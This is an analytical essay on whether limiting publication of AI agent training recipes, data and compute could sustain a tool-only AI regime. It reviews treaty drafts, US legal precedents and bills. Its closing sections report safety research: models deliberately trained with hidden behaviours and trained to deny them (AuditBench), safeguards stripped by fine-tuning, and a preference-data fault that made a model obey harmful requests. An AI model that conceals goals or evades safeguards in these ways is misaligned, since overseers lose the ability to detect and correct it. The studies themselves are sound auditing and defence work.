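A tool-only regime could tolerate weak agents. A few thousand people running a 9-billion-parameter command-line agent would not defeat the purpose of Aguirre's strictest rules, which target expert-level systems. The regime could also be useful even if some people broke its rules, as many laws are.

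Scher and colleagues would reply that superintelligence differs from most things governments ban because "any actor" who built it, anywhere, would threaten everyone. A supporter of the argument could add that weak agents improve, since in sixteen months better data and methods tripled the bug-fixing score of agents built on the same Qwen2.5-Coder weights.

Premise 1 is therefore convincing for agents so dangerous that even one is unacceptable, but doubtful for agents like Tmax. Premise 2 is well supported for agents like Tmax, which outsiders can clearly build from public material, but nobody has shown that they can build the most dangerous kind this way. The argument works only if "general agents" means the same thing in both premises.

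### Premise 2: computing power and skill

Public material is enough to build useful agents as long as companies' weights remain available to download, but matching the leading laboratories from scratch would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Skilled researchers are also scarce. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a leading model. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, which they think is few enough for governments to track.

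The same figures count against premise 2, because if so few people can train a leading model, publishing a recipe won't enable many others to do it. However, inventing a method takes more skill than using it. Thousands of engineers can run a script for GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1, without being able to invent its successor. Restricting a few inventors could therefore hold back many more users, especially now that AI agents can do much of the debugging.

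### Premise 3: the existing stock and rediscovery

A restriction can stop only new publications, because private machines already hold copies of the Nebius repair tasks, Nvidia's trajectories, Ai2's pretraining corpus and the code for every algorithm described so far. It doesn't delay any agent that outsiders can build from these files. The delay for more capable agents starts at zero and grows as the published material falls behind what open research would have produced.

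Restricting publication could still matter, judging by the Qwen2.5-Coder agents. If all publication had stopped in December 2024, when the first of these agents appeared, a builder with the same weights would have had to find the later improvements alone. But those improvements came partly from stronger teacher models, so withholding methods and data would not have prevented all of them.

Independent rediscovery shortens the delay from withholding a paper. Rivals matched R1 within the month and overtook Tmax within about two months, and Cottier guessed that rediscovering the central idea behind GPT-3 would have taken six months. These cases suggest that withholding one paper delays others by weeks or months.

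But these rivals had all read the same literature. Under a general restriction on publication, each group would have to find every step itself. Suppose an agent needs five improvements, each building on the one before, and open research produces one every three months. Outsiders then have all five after 15 months. If one laboratory withholds its improvement and a rival publishes the same idea two months later, outsiders have all five after 17 months. If nobody publishes and a group working alone needs nine months for each step, that group needs 45 months.

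A restriction could achieve a delay of that length only if it covered nearly every country that does the research. Many of the recipes and most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and American builders can read Chinese papers. Nathan Lambert, who led post-training at Ai2 and has since founded an AI laboratory (MATS, *Nathan Lambert*), makes a similar point about proposals to ban powerful open-weight models. He argues that only a global agreement could "add a ceiling on open-source progress", and that the world isn't close to one (Lambert, 2026, *6 months to live for open models*). Scher and colleagues agree that a halt must be global. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

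### Premise 4: limits on computing power

Limiting computing power looks less burdensome than restricting publication, because AI chips are expensive and easier to count than ideas, and scientists could go on publishing. The main objection is that better methods keep reducing the computing power an agent needs.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines how quickly the computation needed to match a capability falls once somebody has reached it, which is the rate that matters most for outsiders. Despite the title, its author expects about a twentyfold fall over the next year, with an interval from twofold to two-hundredfold. One commenter in the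 LessWrong discussion of that estimate thought the figure was too high, but that threefold was too low.

Suppose a regime caps training at 10²⁴ operations, and a forbidden agent takes 10²⁵ to train from scratch today. That training would cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the number of operations required falls by a factor of g each year, training the agent will fall within the cap after log 10 / log g years. The last column of the table shows when the requirement reaches 10²² operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster they would leave unmonitored, could perform 10²² operations in about a week.

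| Yearly gain (g) | Basis | Fits under the cap after | Needs only 16 chips for a week after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 3× | The 2024 estimate | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year | 3 years |
| 20× | MIRI's expectation | 9 months | 2.3 years |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 7 months | 1.8 years |

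The regulator could lower the cap every year. Permitted tools would need less computing too, so a falling cap would harm their developers less than it might seem. But enforcement would get much harder. If the computing the agent needs fell tenfold a year, a cap kept at a tenth of that amount would be down to 10²¹ operations after three years, which a single H100 could perform in about 12 days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the amount of computing monitored must either grow over time or be large from the start. Chips are also getting cheaper, with performance per dollar growing by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

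The table may exaggerate how fast a cap would fail, because efficiency gains partly depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls an improvement scale-independent if it saves the same proportion of computing at every budget, but many important improvements are scale-dependent. Epoch AI reports that in experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper suggests that two scale-dependent improvements could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. If future improvements are similar, builders who must stay under a cap will gain less from them than the leading laboratories.

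The evidence for this is limited. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the estimates for real models depend on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't measure gains from better data or post-training, and Epoch AI thinks better data may explain most of the overall progress.

Part of the benefit of better data comes from distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the computing. A regime that stopped the development of stronger agents would also stop the supply of stronger teachers, so the yearly gain would probably fall below ten even if everyone kept publishing.

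Computing limits work much less well against someone who starts from a downloaded model. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent people from using weights that are already public, so they propose a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of existing models. That would catch some large projects. INTELLECT-3's 740,000 GPU-hours would come to about 10²⁴ operations if the chips worked as efficiently as in pretraining. But even if every one of Tmax's 128,000 attempts had run to the full 65,536 tokens, training the 9-billion-parameter model would have taken about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, counting two operations per parameter to generate each token and six to learn from it. That is 0.6% of the proposed limit and 6% of the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring new training runs.

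A computing limit could largely prevent people from training agents from scratch for a few years, and a restriction on publication might keep the limit effective for longer. No practical computing limit would help against small agents built on downloaded weights. A restriction on publication could slow their improvement, but the existing recipes would still work. This supports the claim that a broad international restriction would help a tool-only regime, but it doesn't show that every such regime must have one, particularly if the regime tolerates weak agents or needs to last only a few years.

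### The debate over "Plan A"

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, recommends combining strict control of AI with the publication of nearly all AI research. Its *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Plan A isn't a tool-only regime, because AI development continues under joint supervision.

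The supplement *AI 2040 transparency plan* calls this "total research transparency". Anyone could read the code, see the experiments and pay to run their own on the latest models. Weights, many training datasets and some settings would stay secret. The plan's main argument for this openness is that "poor regulation" is a greater danger than secret projects. If only the companies understand the technology, officials must rely on advice from the people they are supposed to regulate.

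They also expect openness to slow the race for new methods, because a company gains little from a discovery that its competitors see immediately. For example, companies might stop trying to make models reason in a form that humans can't read. Even if such reasoning made models more capable, it would give no company a lasting advantage, and it would make the models harder to monitor.

The paper acknowledges that methods would probably leak to covert projects. It compares total transparency with two more secretive arrangements and gives "very rough" guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak under each. The table applies those guesses to the example above to give an idea of what secrecy would gain. It assumes that methods improve tenfold a year inside the supervised projects, that outsiders discover nothing themselves, and that the leaked share applies to progress measured in orders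 of magnitude.

| Arrangement | Share leaked | Outsiders' yearly gain | Needs only 16 chips for a week after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly all research is public | 67% | 4.7× | 4.5 years |
| Researchers work in secure sites but can go home, and auditors publish edited reports | 47% | 3.0× | 6.4 years |
| Researchers may not leave or communicate with anyone outside | 14% | 1.4× | 21 years |

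On these figures, ending open publication gains about two years, and preventing researchers from leaving gains another fifteen. The authors say they aren't security experts, so the exact numbers mean little. But a researcher can memorise a new algorithm and take it to another employer or country, so a ban on publication alone would probably achieve much less than sealing the sites. Plan A instead tries to stop dangerous methods from being invented. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that American and Chinese regulators would ban "egregiously dangerous research directions" and that the evidence behind each decision would stay public.

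Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, whose author works at the evaluation group METR, supports the idea. METR now has to justify in advance each piece of information it wants to make public, which makes it hard to discover risks that nobody has thought to ask about. But the author calls the plan "a very tall order", because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

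Critics doubt that the plan is safe. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter objected that outsiders might use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerously capable. The commenter also thought companies would keep racing, because being first is valuable even when others can copy. Another pointed out that a government can relax secrecy later but can't take back what it has published. In a passage from the scenario itself, which appears in the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, researchers consider work on AI that learns on the job, and the public discussion acknowledges that this work would be "a huge gift" to any covert project.

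The disagreement is mainly about which is more likely: that regulators misjudge a danger because outsiders can't check the evidence, or that a secret project succeeds with published methods. Plan A is more persuasive if governments can find secret projects and stop dangerous research before it produces results. The critics' worry about open-weight models is harder to answer, because the agents in the previous sections needed so few chips that no inspector would notice.

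Defenders of open research also object to concentrating knowledge in a few institutions. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI* (2026) argues that the ability to understand AI "shouldn't be locked up in a few hands", which is why the institute releases data, code and methods as well as weights. Lambert thinks broad access makes AI safer and that restricting open models would hold back responsible users more than malicious ones.

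### Tool methods and agent methods

A halt like MIRI's would stop most research on general models, so there would be few new methods to publish. A tool-only regime would let research on tools continue, so it would need a way to tell which results also help people build agents.

GRPO shows how difficult this can be. DeepSeek introduced it in a paper on mathematical reasoning, and the research group that reran six public recipes later used standard GRPO to train a command-line agent, which has almost nothing in common with DeepSeek's use except the algorithm.

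| Part of training | Mathematics solver | Terminal agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | A question with a known answer | A job to finish on a computer |
| Attempt | One piece of reasoning and an answer | Many commands, with the computer's replies |
| Verifier | Compares the final answer with the correct one | Checks the state of the sandbox |
| Text the model learns from | Everything it wrote | Everything it wrote, but not the computer's replies |
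| Algorithm | GRPO | GRPO |

GRPO calculates advantages from rewards in the same way whether an attempt was a page of algebra or forty commands. A regulator therefore could not keep it from agent builders without also holding back mathematics tools.

Scher and colleagues would instead permit research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, and restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI. The GRPO paper had a specific application, mathematics, and a regulator reading it in 2024 would have had to predict that its method would turn out to be general.

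Environments and trajectories are easier to classify than algorithms, because a container with a command line and a set of tests is plainly meant for a system that acts. But the skills they teach carry over to other tasks. Tmax's command-line training made its 9-billion-parameter model much better at competition mathematics when it could use a terminal, so a developer of mathematics tools would also have good reason to use agent environments.

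## Laws and treaties that could restrict methods and data

To restrict agent methods, a regulator would need a legal definition of them and the power to stop people from sharing them. Two versions of a proposed treaty go furthest towards providing both. One is *Article VIII* of the model treaty on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is Article VIII of MIRI's longer draft, by Scher and colleagues.

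### What the draft treaties would restrict

| Subject | The book's treaty | MIRI's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training methods | Improvements to frontier methods that make AI more capable or more efficient | Improvements that bring general-purpose AI significantly closer to superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing needed |
| Training outside large data centres | Decentralised training, and methods optimised for consumer hardware | Decentralised training that would enable superintelligence outside monitored sites, and methods built to evade the computing limits |
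| AI other than machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance superintelligence |
| Chips | Better designs and manufacturing | The same |
| Work on specific applications | No exemption | Exempt if it doesn't advance general abilities |

Both versions divide restricted research into two classes. Governments would monitor "controlled" research and let an international Research Controls division review it. They would prohibit anyone from conducting, funding, hosting, teaching or publishing "banned" research. Scher and colleagues made the list of forbidden acts long because a project might involve a company in one country, an employee in another and chips in a third.

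Neither article specifies which research belongs in which class. The Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would decide case by case and could change the categories as conditions changed. A researcher therefore couldn't tell from the treaty whether a particular paper was legal to publish.

The book's version would probably have covered GRPO, because the method made reinforcement learning more efficient. Under MIRI's draft, the division would have to decide whether that gain was dramatic. MIRI's draft might permit the Tmax recipe because it improves small agents that are far from superintelligence, but the book's version covers any gain in capability or efficiency if the method also works on frontier models.

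It is less clear whether the ban covers data, because both articles define restricted research mainly by methods. A set of repair tasks or recorded trajectories isn't a method, so on a plain reading Nebius and Nvidia could keep releasing theirs. But MIRI's commentary says the ban must cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". That description fits the OpenThoughts-Agent experiments, which compared 95 sources of tasks, even if it doesn't fit the resulting files. The division might also classify environments as "controlled tools", which nobody could supply for banned research. Pretraining corpora seem least likely to be restricted, though Ai2's experiments on the best mixture of web pages might be.

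Neither article exempts work that is already public. If the division banned GRPO, a website that still offered the code might violate the rule against hosting, and a university course that covered the method might violate the rule against teaching.

### Checking compliance

Under MIRI's draft, each country would have an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the limits to them and punishes violations. The agency would also give people a secure way to report restricted discoveries made by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors would check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest hidden research. Whistleblowers could receive money and asylum.

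The agency's workload depends on whom it has to watch. Scher and colleagues think the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. An agency could regularly interview hundreds of people, but someone who improves a set of command-line tasks on two GPUs could be one of the millions with basic knowledge. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware would be hard to detect.

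One proposal is for governments to start with rules on publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Open publication is also the easiest violation to find, since the author announces it. Anonymous uploads would be harder to trace, and removing every copy would be even harder.

### Nuclear secrets

The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made information about producing atomic weapons and fissionable material secret unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided publication was safe. The rule applies even to people who work out such information without access to government secrets, so lawyers call it "born secret". Congress loosened the system in 1954 so that companies could build civilian reactors.

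The government tried to enforce this rule against the press in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. In March a federal judge blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November.

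The order delayed the article by about half a year. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press. Scher and colleagues describe the rule's constitutionality as unresolved.

A government that applied a born-secret rule to AI would start with less control than the United States had over nuclear knowledge in 1946. Most of that knowledge came from a wartime government project, and using it also required uranium or plutonium. Private companies and universities developed most AI methods, often in public, and developers can try the cheaper ones on rented chips.

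### Patents and exports

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government impose a secrecy order on a patent application if disclosure would harm national security. The inventor can't publish the invention and may be unable to use it, but can claim compensation. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. Scher and colleagues note that the government has issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography alone.

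The Invention Secrecy Act would restrict few training recipes because it works through the patent office. The Tmax method, code and tasks, for example, are already online. A secrecy order issued after publication would restrict the applicant, but anyone who had downloaded the files would still have them.

US export controls cover a wide range of technology, and they can apply inside the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, an American company needs a licence before it shares certain controlled technology with a foreign employee. But the Commerce Department's regulations don't apply to most information that its owner has made freely available to the public, for example on an open website. They also exempt fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. A company might therefore need a licence to send an unpublished method to a laboratory in Beijing, but not to post the same method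 publicly online.

The same exemption limits the effect of blacklisting a company. In January 2025, the Commerce Department added Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the company. Z.ai can still read Ai2's papers and download its public datasets.

The department has sometimes narrowed the exemption. Since 2020 it has controlled files posted online that a 3D printer or milling machine can use directly to make a gun, but not ordinary written descriptions. A similar rule for AI might control a ready-to-run environment but not a paper that explains how to build one. The department's January 2025 rule on AI was narrower, controlling the weights of the most powerful closed models and exempting published weights. In May 2025 the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

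### The encryption cases

Encryption is the best precedent for restricting software, because until 1996 the US State Department controlled its export as a weapon under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations.

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The department told him he needed a licence. Bernstein sued in 1995, and the department then dropped that requirement for the paper but kept it for the program. A district court ruled for him, and in 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed. They held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and did too little to protect applicants.

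The decision never became a binding precedent because the appeal court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed the regulations before they could rule. From January 2000, people could post encryption source code publicly if they notified the government. That same year, another appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

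The controls had also treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department allowed exports of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with printed source code, but ruled that a disk containing the same code was a munition that needed an export licence. The makers of the encryption program PGP legally exported its code as books, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages to rebuild the program. An AI agent could do the same work today with much less effort, so a rule that allowed written training recipes but banned the code would mostly delay the least capable builders.

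### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board could not compel them, but the journals held the papers back, and flu researchers agreed to pause similar experiments.

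Officials then failed to find a workable way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions and new information, the board voted for full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared by June.

The Dutch government went further and required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one in April. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the requirement was lawful. A researcher can therefore need a licence to publish in one country when the same requirement would be very hard to defend in another.

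### Prior restraint in the United States

A prior restraint is a court order or licensing rule that stops people from speaking, instead of punishing them afterwards. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints because they keep the public from seeing what the government wants to suppress. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused, by 6 votes to 3, to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. It said any prior restraint carries a "heavy presumption" against its validity. The Court has suggested narrow exceptions, such as for publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

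Judge Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article fell within such an exception, partly because Congress had passed a law against disclosing that kind of information. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but the government would still have to show that a particular publication threatened grave harm. This would be hard to show for Tmax, which helps a small model repair programs. The government would have a better case against a method that let ordinary computers train an extremely dangerous system. That case would be weaker if similar methods were already public, because blocking one more publication would then prevent little harm.

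The treaty's Research Controls division could redefine what people may publish, so it would face the objection raised in Bernstein's case. When a government licenses speech, the Supreme Court requires quick decisions and prompt court review. Signing a treaty wouldn't remove these limits, because the Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement can't override constitutional rights.

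Punishing someone after publication is easier to justify than preventing publication, but it usually requires a link to a specific crime. Federal law prohibits distributing bomb-making instructions if the distributor intends them to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans one. Someone who publicly posts a recipe for training AI agents rarely has such intent or knowledge.

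The government has more freedom to restrict help to particular recipients. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as using international law. The Court stressed that the ban didn't cover independent speech. By that reasoning, a law against coaching a designated group in how to train AI agents would be much more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than a law against publishing a textbook on the subject.

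First Amendment protection is less certain for datasets and environments than for papers. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacies' records of what doctors prescribed, the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. That helps a group publishing a corpus of web text. It is less clear whether trajectories are speech, because a machine wrote them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Still, the people who choose, check and publish a collection could argue that their selection is speech, as an anthology editor's is.

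Runnable environments are probably the easiest to regulate. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that computer code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A government could make the same argument about a container that trains agents. But the DVD program did one thing that Congress had specifically banned. An environment also contains readable instructions and tests, and people use it to evaluate agents as well as train them.

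### Secrecy by the developers

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private employers, so a laboratory can keep a recipe secret through employment contracts and security measures without any new law. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, examined what this would take. They identified 44 ways an adversary could obtain a laboratory's methods, in nine categories, drawing partly on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts.

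An adversary can sometimes learn a method without breaking into a computer. The experts rated spying through people and exploiting mistakes by staff or in procedures as highly feasible, even for adversaries with modest resources. An employee might reveal a method in a conference talk or a conversation at a party. The most valuable ideas aren't necessarily harder to steal, because some, like the transformer's central mechanism, can be explained in a few sentences.

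Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the main principle, which means limiting both who knows a method and how much of it any one person knows. At a laboratory training an agent, one team might know the data mixture and another the update formula, and only a few people would know both. The measures become stricter over five security levels, each matched to a more capable adversary than the last.

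| Security level | Main measures | Effect on ordinary research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | Basic security and access only for those who need it | Small |
| 3 | Formal classification of information, programs to detect disloyal staff, separated networks, checks on suppliers | Noticeable, but probably manageable for a company |
| 4 and 5 | Isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-style vetting, limits on remote work, travel and communication | Severe, and some measures may need government help and years of preparation |

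At the top levels, researchers might no longer be able to compare failed training runs with colleagues on another project, or describe a problem to someone at a conference. Protecting weights restricts daily work less, because a company can store them on secure servers while its researchers keep talking to one another.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods companies should protect, but they single out post-training methods as a possible concern because small teams can use them cheaply to improve public models. Most agent recipes are post-training methods. But the framework excludes raw datasets and knowledge that is already public. It could help a closed laboratory protect its next algorithm, but it would not restrict Nvidia's published trajectories or stop a university from publishing its work.

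### American bills in 2026

None of the main American bills on superintelligence or distillation in 2026 expressly bans publishing training methods or data. Any that haven't passed by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has penalties that are nearly as severe. According to Sanders and Casar, violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Reason reports that the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. But the Act bans developing, possessing, funding and deploying an AI system, and a paper, trajectory or set of test programs isn't an AI system.

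Some publishers would still have reason to worry, because the ban covers systems that people can "easily" modify to reach human-level performance across many tasks. If someone published an easy way to turn a permitted model into a forbidden one, the model's owner might then be at legal risk even though the paper's author was not. A prosecutor could accuse the author of aiding a violation, but would normally have to prove that the author intended to help. Sanders and Casar also want the United States to promote export controls abroad, and these could cover methods if a later law or regulation defined the controls that way. Cappelletti (2026) of the Associated Press wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

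The bills on distillation have more support. In April 2026 the U.S. House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 for the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would have the government publish a list of foreign entities that extract the abilities of closed American models. Those entities could then face export restrictions and sanctions, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In August senators from both parties introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, which has nearly the same stated purpose.

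The House bill targets collecting outputs, not publishing them. LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283* summarises the forbidden "model extraction attack" as querying a closed model to copy it or train a competitor while evading the owner's access controls. Open-SWE-Traces would fall outside that definition because both its teacher models are open-weight. A foreign group that secretly harvested Claude's answers and then posted them could be put on the list for harvesting them, but people who downloaded the file would not have queried Claude.

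Even so, a broad definition could discourage researchers who query closed models for legitimate reasons. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill's aim but wants changes to protect such research. A milder October bill would have the government's standards institute write guidance on distillation, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

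Congress has also begun to look at the supply of training data. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models. A ban on such sales would affect companies that sell expert-written tasks, but not free collections unless Congress also regulated publication.

An older bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, comes much closer to limiting publication. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in the U.S. Senate in January 2025. It would forbid Americans from intentionally transferring "information relating to research" on AI directly to China or to Chinese universities and companies, with no exemption for published work. It would allow fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies. Emailing an unpublished recipe to a laboratory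 in Beijing would clearly violate it. Posting the recipe on a public website might not count as a direct transfer, but a cautious university lawyer could still advise against it.

Hawley's bill would also ban imports of Chinese AI technology and intellectual property, which it defines broadly enough to include copyrighted works that could contribute to AI. If downloading counts as importing, the ban could cover DeepSeek's R1 report and the Qwen weights that many American recipes start from. The ban would face a direct constitutional obstacle in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). In that case, which involved a copy of the Chinese magazine *Peking Review*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it.

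Some laws already require disclosure rather than restrict it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to post information about their training data. Neither law makes developers release the data itself.

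## Costs to alignment research and reproducibility

A law broad enough to stop people from publishing agent methods could also stop much safety research, because both often depend on the same files. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend and to detect when they don't. They can do some of this work by sending questions to a model through a paid interface and reading its answers. The rest requires retraining a model, examining its internals or searching its training data.

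### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers of open-weight models usually add safeguards late in training, and users can remove them with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it has never read dangerous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of public text, and varied what they removed from that text.

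Their filter checked each document against a list of terms that a Llama model had extracted from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern. The strictest version of the filter deleted the rest, while a milder version used a small classifier to check some of them and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

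The team then tested the models on knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models did about as well as chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably drop. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could. But the models could still use a dangerous passage if somebody pasted it into the prompt, and no defence the team tried worked when an attacker did this and also fine-tuned the model.

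Nobody could run this experiment through a paid interface, because the provider would have to pretrain a new model for every version of the filter. Researchers can afford to run it with a public corpus. Training one of these models takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations by the usual formula, which is roughly $32,000 of computing.

The result matters for a tool-only regime because few other safeguards still work once weights are released. It is unclear whether a similar filter could keep a general model from becoming an agent. That may be harder, since agents rely more on ordinary programming skills than on a small set of specialised facts.

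### Models with planted flaws

It is hard to test a method for finding hidden flaws without already knowing what the flaws are. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They taught each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations or from invented documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

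An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the flaw. With ordinary chat alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many pieces of raw text for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall. One of them, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

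These results partly undercut the case for openness, since the best tools didn't need the weights. But having a model continue raw text requires bypassing the chat format, which many paid services don't allow. To plant the flaws, the researchers also needed weights they could retrain. They had some private help, because several of them worked at Anthropic and they generated the example conversations with a version of Claude trained to help without refusing. They have released the models, training data and code, so anyone with a new detection method can compare it with theirs on the same 56 models.

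### Tracing behaviour to training data

When a fully open model does something unexpected, researchers can search its training data for the cause. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches trillions of tokens of training text for the words of a model's answer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, for each word of the answer the program finds the longest passage starting there that also occurs in the training data, then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, one match was "Born on March 30, 1968, in". A match shows where the model could have learned a phrase, but not that the document caused the answer.

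To establish a cause, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* does this for a real fault in Ai2's OLMo 2 7B. The fault appeared during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Afterwards, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, if they included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

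Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, compared activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads text. Let b be the average difference between the activations for the new, compliant answers and those for the old refusals. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, let d be the difference between the activations for the accepted answer and the rejected one. The score of a pair is

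cos(b, d) = b·d / (|b| |d|),

which is high if the pair pushed the model in the direction it actually moved. Many of the highest-scoring pairs looked mislabelled, with a harmful answer marked as better than a refusal. Goodfire changed the data in three ways and repeated the preference training each time.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
| --- | --- |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
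| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the worst four of the 20 models that wrote it | 84% |

Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30. The experiment was possible because Ai2 had published the pairs, the training recipe and the weights from before and after this stage.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* looked for such problems before training, mainly in the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3. It found examples that taught models to invent web links and to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics. Its corrections only partly fixed these faults. Goodfire sells software for this kind of analysis, so it has an interest in the method's success.

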